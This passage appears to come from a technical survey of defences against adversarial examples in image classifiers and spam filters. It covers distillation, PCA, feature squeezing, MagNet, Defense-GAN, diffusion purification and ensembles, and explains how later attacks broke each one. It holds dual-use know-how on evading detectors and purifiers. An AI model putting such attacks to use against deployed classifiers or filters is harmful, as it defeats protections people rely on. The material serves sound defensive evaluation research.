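Robust distillation, also called adversarial distillation, is a different method with a confusingly similar name. The teacher is a network that has already had adversarial training, and the student also sees adversarial examples. In a typical version, the student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\,D\big(g(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $f$ is the student, $g$ the teacher, $D$ a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\delta$ a perturbation that PGD finds by attacking the student. If the teacher gives a clean photograph 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "frog", the student learns to give the same probabilities for the attacked photograph. This resembles TRADES, except that the student's target is the teacher's output on the clean image and not its own.

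The method's robustness comes from training on attacked images, and the soft labels are meant to make that training more effective. It is mainly useful for producing a robust network small enough for a phone or camera, since a small network can learn more from a large robust teacher than from hard labels. It takes more computation than defensive distillation, because the defender has to attack the student throughout training and needs a robust teacher first.

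Raising the temperature in robust distillation needn't inflate the logits either. If the teacher trained at $T=1$, its logits are normal in size, and a student that matches its probabilities at $T=20$ has logits of about the same size. In defensive distillation, the inflation began when the first network trained at a high temperature.

Research on robust distillation is still active, with recent methods including *DARD* (2025). *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) and *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) both use more than one teacher. For example, one teacher can be an ordinary network that is very accurate on clean images, and a second can be a robust network. *AdaGAT* uses a small guide network, which is a closely related idea.

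The names do not always distinguish the two methods. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* uses "defensive distillation" for a method that trains on the intermediate images an attack produces while creating an adversarial example. Readers of claims about "distillation" therefore need to check whether the student saw adversarial examples during training.

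## Dimension reduction and input cleaning

Adversarial training and distillation change how a network learns. A defender can also change the input before it reaches the network. Dimension reduction describes each input with fewer numbers, and input cleaning tries to turn an altered input back into a normal one. The two overlap because many cleaning methods compress the input and then rebuild it.

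In a linear model, tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Dimension reduction leaves fewer inputs to add up. It can also remove directions in which natural data barely vary. Suppose the training images have a typical spread of 0.01 in one direction, and the classifier gives that direction a weight of 5. On ordinary images, the direction moves the score by only about 0.05, so it hardly affects accuracy and training does little to shrink the weight. But an attacker who moves an image by 0.5 in that direction shifts the score by 2.5. Discarding the direction removes this weakness with almost no loss of accuracy.

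Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, quantified the argument for linear classifiers. If the defender keeps only $K$ of the $N$ numbers that describe an input, an $L_\infty$ attack distorts the score by about $K/N$ as much as it would without the defense. Keeping 39 of 784 would cut the distortion to about a twentieth. The result requires sparse data, meaning that a few numbers are enough to describe each input well.

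### Principal component analysis

A defender can build a classifier on principal component analysis (PCA) as follows:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average training input $\mu$ from every input.
2. Find the components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it.
3. Keep the first $k$ components as the columns of a matrix $V$, and replace each input with the $k$ numbers $z = V^{\top}(x-\mu)$.
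4. Train a new classifier on $z$.
5. Repeat with several values of $k$, and choose one by clean accuracy and robust accuracy on held-out data.

The attack in the last step has to account for the PCA. If it targets the original classifier instead, the defender will pick the $k$ that works best against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same value. The first component raises or lowers both together, and the second raises one while lowering the other. With $k=1$, PCA erases a perturbation of +0.1 on one pixel and −0.1 on the other, but leaves a perturbation of +0.1 on both unchanged.

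### Dropping a feature can help or hurt

Take a linear classifier with two features, weights (3, 4) and a threshold of 0. The $L_2$ distance from a point to the decision boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector:

$$d = \frac{|3x_1+4x_2|}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}$$

If the defender drops the second feature, the weight vector's length falls from 5 to 3.

| Point | Score with both features | Distance | Score with the first only | Distance |
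|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The first point becomes harder to attack because the removed feature was 0, so it added nothing to the score but gave the attacker another value to change. The second point becomes easier to attack because the removed feature supplied 3.2 of its score of 5.

Removing a direction therefore helps if the classifier gives it a lot of weight but it contributes little to the scores of real inputs. PCA instead ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but separates two classes well.

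### Attacking within the kept components

A white-box attacker can simply work with the components that remain. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original input is

$$\nabla_x L = V\,\nabla_z L$$

which is a combination of the kept components. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget who follows this gradient wastes none of it on directions that PCA will erase. Random noise fares much worse. If PCA keeps 25 of 784 components, it removes about 97% of the noise's squared length on average. A test with noise, or with examples made against the original network, will therefore flatter the defence. On the other hand, PCA is a linear step with an exact gradient, so it doesn't mask anything and ordinary PGD is a fair test.

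Bhagoji and colleagues proposed the defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). They tested it on support vector machines and neural networks, using image and human activity recognition data. They also tried "anti-whitening", which shrinks the low-variance components relative to the others instead of removing them. A white-box attacker who knew about the defence reportedly needed about twice the resources to succeed. This is a modest gain, and it depends on what the defended model is compared with.

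Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST with the same fully connected network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. Accuracy was at least 97% with more than 25 components and lower with fewer. The version with 25 was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took a change nearly three times as large as the one needed to fool the version that kept all 784.

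But almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network was even harder to fool, and more accurate (99.5%). A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, so it needs the pixels in their original layout, which PCA destroys. Bhagoji and colleagues had described how to get around this by turning the $k$ numbers back into an image before classifying it. When Carlini and Wagner put this step in front of a convolutional network, the network was no more robust than before, so the threefold gain came from improving a weak design.

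*DefensiveDR* (2023) uses dimension reduction to defend against adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by a large amount. It reports that accuracy under two patch attacks rose from 38.8% to 66.2%, compared with 60% for the better of two earlier defences. It also argues that the method works in white-box settings because it makes no assumptions about access to the model. This doesn't follow, because a white-box test depends on whether the attacker designs the patch to survive the reduction, not on how much the defence needs to know about the model.

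### PCA as a detector

PCA can also be used to detect attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial digits had unusually large values on the last principal components, where natural images have values near zero. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero because the digits are centered in the frame. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. The attack had slightly changed the border pixels, and the detector was picking up those changes.

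On CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame, natural and adversarial images showed no difference. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the first $k$ principal components. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same workaround, in which the attacker limits the variance of the later components while searching for an adversarial example.

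Li and colleagues applied PCA to the network's hidden layers instead of the image, and passed the result through a chain of linear classifiers, any of which could reject the input. Against an older attack, the first classifier in the chain caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. In a test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the attacker didn't know about the detector, the first classifier caught 62% of adversarial examples on MNIST and wrongly flagged 37% of genuine images. The full chain rejected 92% of genuine images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

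### Feature selection in spam and malware filters

A spam or malware filter may start with tens of thousands of features, such as words or calls to the operating system. Feature selection keeps only those that best separate the classes. According to *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018), studies disagree on whether reducing features improves security, with the PCA work of Bhagoji and colleagues contradicting work by Biggio and colleagues.

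One likely reason is that the answer depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can change every feature slightly, having fewer features reduces the total effect. But a spammer changes whole words, so a filter is harder to evade if it spreads its weight over many of them. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 5. One filter gives a spam message a score of 10 by adding 0.5 for each of 20 suspicious words, and a slimmed-down filter reaches the same score by adding 2.5 for each of 4. The spammer has to remove ten words to get past the first filter but only two to get past the second.

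Feature selection also makes substitution easier. Suppose a full filter gives "cheap" a weight of 2.0 and "inexpensive" a weight of 1.5. Most spam in the training data uses "cheap", so feature selection drops "inexpensive" as redundant. A spammer who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" lowers the score by 0.5 on the full filter and by 2.0 on the reduced one, without changing the message's meaning. Li and Vorobeychik called this problem "feature cross-substitution" in 2014. Malware authors can make similar swaps when an operating system offers several functions for the same job.

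The remedy is to merge equivalent features instead of choosing among them. A single feature for "contains cheap, inexpensive or low-cost" also reduces the number of dimensions, and swapping one of these words for another doesn't change the score. However, the defender has to know which features are equivalent, and an attacker may think of a synonym that isn't on the list.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, kept the pixels in place and made their values coarser. One of their two methods reduces each pixel to $i$ bits:

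$$x_{\text{squeezed}} = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

With $i=4$, a pixel value of 0.32 is scaled to 4.8, rounded to 5 and scaled back to 0.33. With $i=1$, every pixel becomes black or white. The other method smooths the image, for instance with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window and so removes isolated specks.

They tested each squeezer in front of an unchanged network. The table averages accuracy over nine to eleven attacks, depending on the dataset.

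| Dataset and squeezer | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on attacked images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.8%, 93.1% | 2.3%, 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 94.8%, 89.3% | 2.3%, 77.3% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 69.7%, 65.4% | 2.8%, 68.1% |

All the attacks targeted the network without the squeezer. The one-bit filter is well suited to MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and a change of 0.3 can't push them past the cutoff of 0.5. It does nothing against attacks that change a few pixels completely, such as the $L_0$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, under which accuracy stayed at 0%.

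Xu and colleagues didn't recommend using a squeezer on its own. They pointed out that an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly grey to a person, and the one-bit filter would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. They used squeezing to detect attacks instead. Their detector runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

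$$\text{score} = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\rVert_1$$

If squeezing changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold, which was about 1.14 for the best CIFAR-10 detector. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of genuine images would exceed it.

The best detectors, which combined several squeezers, caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from some attacks but only 21% of those from FGSM. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for most uses. If 10 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch eight or nine of them and reject about 500 genuine images.

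Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the feature-squeezing detector by increasing the strength of standard attacks, without any knowledge of the squeezers. On CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$, the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence margin, from 10 to 50 increased the untargeted success rate against the detector from 32% to 96%. On MNIST, raising it from 10 to 40 increased the rate from 0% to 87%. A related attack that also limits the $L_1$ size of the change to the image did better in most settings, reaching 97% on MNIST.

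Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, which slightly understates it. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ change rose from 0.27 to 1.42, nearly three times the limit of 0.5 used on RobustBench. So the detector did force these attacks to make larger changes, though an attack that accounted for the squeezers would probably need smaller ones.

Small studies still test squeezing on adversarial examples made against the undefended network. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, reused such examples and found that reducing MNIST images to 16 grey levels raised accuracy under PGD from 32.5% to 46.6% at a budget of 0.15. They present the result only as an illustration. An attacker who uses BPDA to approximate a gradient through the rounding should succeed more often.

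### Autoencoders and MagNet

PCA can only combine pixels linearly. An autoencoder is a neural network that can reduce an input's dimension nonlinearly. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from them. It learns to reproduce natural images, so defenders hope it will leave out anything else, including an adversarial perturbation.

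*NeuralSentinel* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues, 2024) describes two places to put a cleaning step. It can clean the image before the classifier receives it, or sit inside the classifier and clean the features extracted by the early layers. Neither option changes the classifier's own weights. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) proposes a denoising autoencoder, which learns to return a clean image whether or not its input was corrupted. It also proposes using the autoencoder's compressed representation directly, and a cascade that combines these ideas.

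The best-known defence of this type is MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017. It passes each image through an autoencoder and classifies the result, and its detectors reject images that the autoencoder changes too much. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker would know how the defence worked but not its weights, and they proposed choosing at random among several autoencoders to make the defence less predictable.

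Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet later that year under the same assumption. They trained their own autoencoders and made adversarial examples that fooled them. These examples also fooled MagNet, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection because autoencoders trained on similar images learn to remove much the same things.

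### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator $G$ that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), never gives the classifier the original input. It searches for the generated image that is closest to the input and classifies that instead:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{label} = \text{classifier}\big(G(z^*)\big)$$

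If the generator could produce only natural digits, projecting an input onto its range would remove any unnatural perturbation. But the classifier may still misclassify some of the images the generator can produce. The attacker can search over $z$ for one that is close to the original and gets the wrong label. A perfect projection would leave that image unchanged, since the generator can already produce it.

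Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind on MNIST, so the principle behind Defense-GAN gives no protection. In practice, however, it was the one defence in their study that they only partly broke. Defense-GAN finds $z^*$ by a limited run of gradient descent, which often ends at a different image from the one the attacker planned. Using BPDA instead, they succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy came from errors in the search, not from the generator's model of digits, so relying on it would be unwise. Defense-GAN also needs a generator that can reproduce the data well, which is much harder to achieve for photographs than for digits.

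### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models, which turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, are much better generators. In 2022 Nie and colleagues used one for a defence called DiffPure. It starts by adding random noise to the input:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\;x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. The perturbation survives if the defender adds too little noise, but the model may draw a different object if they add too much.

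A formula from Xiao and colleagues shows why this looked promising. If the diffusion model is accurate, the probability that purification turns input $x$ into image $\hat{x}$ is proportional to

$$p(\hat{x})\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $p(\hat{x})$ is how likely the image is to occur naturally. The output should therefore be both natural and close to the input. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, several points above the adversarially trained networks of the time.

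### Why purification was hard to test

An attacker who wants the gradient has to work backwards through the whole chain of denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the gradient may vanish or explode, storing every step takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes from run to run. Testers therefore took shortcuts that weakened their attacks.

The most common approximation was BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how much purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the approximation works reasonably well. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so BPDA's gradient is a poor approximation of the true one.

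Nie and colleagues had used a better technique, the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this method too, because its result depends on how accurately the software solves that equation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients, averaged them over the randomness in the purification, and found that DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, did worse than their designers had reported. It also raises doubts about testing purification with AutoAttack, because the AutoAttack version meant for randomised models had in some cases been weaker against purification than the standard version.

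The number of trials also matters. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing a single purification of each attacked image ignores the risk that an attacker will submit the same image again. If the classifier gets an attacked image wrong after 20% of purifications, a single trial has an 80% chance of counting the image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

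### DiffBreak

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went through the code of earlier evaluations and found mistakes even in those that were supposed to use exact gradients. To save memory, such code keeps only the intermediate images and recalculates each denoising step on the way back. The recalculated steps have to match the originals exactly, and often they didn't:

- A widely used software library rounded the time values, so the backward pass could run the model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
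- Some code didn't reuse the same random noise in both passes. This hardly matters for DiffPure but can spoil the gradient for defences whose steps depend on the noise.
- GDMP steers each denoising step towards the original input. The attacker's changes therefore also affect the output through this guidance, and earlier code left that path out of the gradient.
- Many attacks averaged over too few random draws, which left the gradient noisy.

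Correcting the gradient was enough to lower robust accuracy, even with a single purification per image. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.1% under the best earlier attack to 48.1%, and GDMP's fell from 24.5% to 19.5%.

Kassis and colleagues then purified each attacked image ten times and scored the results in two ways. The "worst of ten" score counts an image as safe only if the classifier gets it right every time. The majority score uses the most common of the ten labels. Both rows below use AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

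| Gradient used by the attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

With the majority vote, a tester who relied on BPDA would have credited DiffPure with 72% instead of 39%. Each figure comes from 256 images and could be off by about five points either way, but the gap between them is much larger.

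Which score is fairer depends on the system. Someone uploading spam or phishing pages can usually keep trying, so the worst of ten is closer to the real risk and may even understate it. A login system that locks people out after a few failures gives an attacker fewer chances. The majority vote is the better way to deploy a purifier, but it multiplies the computation. If one purification takes 100 steps, a vote over ten purifications requires 1,000 runs of the diffusion model for each image. An adversarially trained network does better than 39% with a single pass, and the best one reaches about 75%.

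Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they say refutes the idea that purification projects images back onto natural ones. It shows that a gradient calculated through the purifier accounts for how the purifier responds to the input, so an attacker can use the gradient to steer the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The formula from Xiao and colleagues assumed an accurate diffusion model, and an attacker can look for inputs where the model is inaccurate. But the theorem is less informative than the experiments, because only running attacks can show how many such inputs exist within a given budget.

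The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a newer defence that generates the output entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance. The software leaves this guidance out of the gradient unless the tester requests second derivatives, so the original evaluation had almost no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network. With the correct gradient and 128 purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.7% in the worst case and 25.8% by majority vote.

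### Smooth perturbations

The remaining accuracy under majority voting seems to come from the noise, which masks changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack whose changes vary smoothly across the image. It passes the image through a series of blurring filters and tunes the filters and a direct perturbation together to cause errors. Because neighbouring pixels change together, adding noise and then denoising doesn't remove the effect.

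This attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier still gave only 0.8% accuracy.

These figures aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack doesn't limit the change to each pixel. It instead uses LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, to keep the altered image looking like the original. The result shows that the defence fails against another kind of change that people would barely notice, but it doesn't refute a claim about $L_\infty$ robustness, which the exact-gradient attacks had already weakened. PCA is vulnerable to the same kind of change, because the leading components of natural images are also mostly smooth patterns, and PCA doesn't remove a perturbation that stays within the components it keeps.

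### Purification in 2026

The recent paper *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also questions whether purifiers restore the original image. It maps how purifiers respond to small perturbations at each location and finds few places where they bring back the original response. More often they smooth the perturbation or turn it into a consistent shift in one direction. This may be enough to defeat an attack that wasn't designed for it, but an attacker can plan for a consistent response.

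*TARO* (2026) confirms that standard purifiers fail against the smooth attack, with both a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure scoring 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It proposes a purifier that optimises the image using a diffusion model, and reports that this purifier stays substantially more robust, both when attacked directly and when given examples made against DiffPure.

This is encouraging but far from settled. The direct attack is the more important of the two tests, but it is reliable only if it calculates the gradient accurately through a purifier that runs its own optimisation. MimicDiffusion also looked strong in its designers' tests, until someone else calculated the gradient correctly. No uncertified version of purification has yet kept a high score after outsiders tested it with exact gradients and repeated purifications. Some certified defences use purification as their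 denoising step, and their guarantees don't depend on the quality of an attack.

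## Ensembles of models and of defences

Engineers have long combined classifiers into ensembles to raise accuracy on unaltered inputs, because separately trained models make somewhat different mistakes. They also use ensembles as a defence, in the hope that an input altered to fool one model won't fool the others.

### Voting, averaging and random selection

In a majority vote, the ensemble outputs the class that the most models predict. A stricter rule accepts a prediction only if all the models agree, and otherwise rejects the input. The defender can also average the models' probabilities and pick the class with the highest average, or randomly select one model for each query and use only its prediction.

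Voting and averaging can give different answers. Suppose three models give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. Two of the three vote for it, but its average probability is 0.42, so averaging gives the wrong answer. An attacker can therefore beat an average by making one model very confident in the wrong class, but must fool two of the three models to beat the vote.

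Now suppose an attack fools each of three models with probability 0.2, and fooled models agree on the wrong label. If the failures are independent, the attack fools a majority with probability

$$3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

so voting roughly halves the risk. If the same inputs fool all three models, the probability stays at 0.2 and the extra models add nothing. A rule that requires unanimity lowers the risk to 0.008 with independent failures, but it also stays at 0.2 if they coincide. Random selection gives 0.2 either way.

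Independent failures also help only if each model is fairly robust. If an attack fools each of three models 90% of the time, and the models fail independently, it fools the majority 97% of the time.

### Why the failures coincide

Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change under slight noise. A perturbation that exploits such a feature in one network is likely to work on the others, which is a common explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

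Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *DVERGE* that an ordinary ensemble helps little. They averaged the outputs of small CIFAR-10 networks and attacked the average with 50-step PGD. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, accuracy was 1.1% with three networks and 2.8% with eight. At 0.02, both ensembles had zero accuracy.

Besides relying on transfer, a white-box attacker can search for one perturbation that works on all the models at once. In the linear example with 784 pixels, the best attack on one model shifts its score by 7.84. Suppose there are three such models whose weights have unrelated signs. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction that pushes at least two of the three scores the wrong way. Each model's score is then pushed the wrong way at three quarters of the pixels and the right way at the remaining quarter, so it shifts by half of 7.84,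 or 3.92.

The attacker can make up for this by doubling the budget. Against eight unrelated models the attacker needs about 3.7 times the budget, and for larger ensembles the budget needed grows with the square root of the number of models. Robustness therefore improves slowly as models are added, even in the ideal case where they are unrelated. The figure of 0.104 applies to an attacker who doesn't account for the whole ensemble.

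### Ensembles of spam filters

Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied ensembles of spam filters before deep networks became the usual target. In one approach, the defender trains each linear filter on a random subset of the emails or the words, then averages the filters. A filter trained without the most informative word has to use other words, so averaging spreads the weight more evenly. A spammer then has to change more words. Filters with many features are harder to evade than filters with few for the same reason. Spreading the weight doesn't help against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, because the sum of the absolute weights can stay the same.

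Biggio, Fumera and Roli also proposed randomising the filter so that spammers couldn't learn its exact rule. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) object in *MTDeep* that such methods lose a lot of accuracy on clean inputs and that Biggio, Fumera and Roli's method doesn't extend to deep networks.

### Training networks to disagree about the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for differing. The networks can't differ about the correct class without losing accuracy, so the reward applies to the probabilities they give the wrong classes. For each image, training minimises

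$$\sum_k L(F_k, y) \;-\; \alpha H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta\log\det(M^{\top}M)$$

Here $F_k$ is the output of network $k$, $\bar F$ is the average output, and $H$ is entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. Each column of $M$ contains one network's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the networks put their leftover probability on entirely different wrong classes, and 0 if two of them distribute it the same way. Without the entropy term, the networks would learn to give the correct class a probability of 1, leaving nothing to diversify.

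With three networks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ensemble's clean error from 6.78% to 6.56%. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. In a separate timing test, the method added about 10% to training time.

But the extra terms control only the outputs on unaltered training images. For an image of a dog, one network can give "frog" a higher probability than "ship" and another can do the reverse, yet the same perturbation can still make both misclassify the image.

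The original test was also flawed because PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel by at most one full budget. A pixel that started at the bottom of its allowed range could therefore get no higher than its original value. This probably explains why an otherwise identical attack that started from the original image was often more effective than PGD, a result that Tramèr and colleagues found odd.

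Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, without changing the budget of 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding a boundary attack | 5% |
| Repeating the boundary attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the drop came from running PGD properly. The boundary attack removed only the last seven points.

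They also broke EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. They attacked the average of the three outputs, which the defence doesn't use, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. They didn't need the better attack of concentrating on any two of the networks, which are enough to win the vote.

### Error-correcting output codes

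Verma and Swami (2019) borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where a sender adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Each class gets a codeword, and each network learns to predict one bit of it. If $A_{y,i}$ is bit $i$ of the codeword for class $y$, training pushes network $i$ towards

$$f_i(x) = A_{y,i}$$

The ensemble then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs.

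For example, five networks could use these codewords:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 |
| Dog | 11100 |
| Frog | 00111 |
| Ship | 11011 |

Any two codewords differ in at least three places, so if an attack on an image of a cat flips one bit, "cat" is still the closest match. The attacker has to fool at least two networks, for example by flipping the first two bits to give 11000, which is closer to "dog". Each network also has a different task (the one for the first bit separates dogs and ships from cats and frogs), which was supposed to make it harder for attacks to transfer between networks.

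Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn almost any image nearly flat grey. They cited the rapid fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but 40% is far too high for a budget of 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which squashed each output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took a second logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps made the gradient inaccurate. They removed the unnecessary steps and used Carlini and Wagner's loss on the raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, which brought accuracy below 5%.

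The codes could correct a few independent errors, but an attacker who follows the gradient of the whole ensemble can change several bits at once.

*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports accuracy up to 17.4 percentage points higher than Verma and Swami's method on attacked CIFAR-10 images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Verma and Swami's method had almost none. Later work on the idea includes *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), which aims to learn the codewords.

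### DVERGE and the limits of low transfer

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the weaknesses that networks share. Their method takes two training images, say a cat $x$ and a ship $x_s$. It alters the ship slightly until a hidden layer $h_j$ of network $j$ responds to it much as it does to the cat. A person still sees a ship, so the alteration captures something that network $j$ mistakes for a cat. The other networks then learn to label the altered image as a ship. Network $i$ minimises

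$$\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big), \qquad x'_j = \arg\min_{\lVert z-x_s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert h_j(z)-h_j(x)\rVert_2^2$$

All the networks keep learning this way, whereas the extra networks in ensemble adversarial training stay frozen. No network trains on attacks against itself, so each can keep its own weaknesses as long as the others don't share them.

The method reduced transfer. At a budget of 0.03, 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one of three networks also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for the method of Pang and colleagues. But when Yang and colleagues attacked the three networks together at the same budget, accuracy was only 2.2%. Each network still had its own weaknesses, and the attacker could exploit them all with one perturbation.

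They also compared ensembles of eight networks trained in different ways. GAL, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, trains the networks so that their input gradients point in different directions. In the transfer test, the attacker used ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and the defence succeeded on an image only if it classified all 30 versions correctly.

| Training of the eight networks | Clean accuracy | White-box, budget 0.01 | White-box, budget 0.03 | Transfer, budget 0.03 |
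|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 38.8% | 0.9% | 21.7% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 48.9% | 74.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 72.3% | 40.8% | 76.8% |

DVERGE was the best of the diversity methods. Its clean accuracy was far higher than that of adversarial training, but it was much less robust against a white-box attacker with a normal budget. It also took nearly as long to train, at 10.5 hours for three networks, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

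The 65.0% accuracy in the transfer column depends on the attacker not knowing the method. Accuracy fell to 32.0% when the attacker trained substitute ensembles with DVERGE.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered white-box accuracy by 8.1 points at a perturbation size of 0.03. The combination may suit a system whose weights are secret.

The number of networks mattered little once they had adversarial training. White-box accuracy at 0.03 was 48.2% with three networks and 48.9% with eight, although eight needed nearly three times the computation per image.

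### Attackers who can only send queries

*Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences against an attacker who has the training images but not the model weights. The attacker asks the defended system to label the images, trains a substitute model on those labels, and attacks the system with adversarial examples made on the substitute. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.05.

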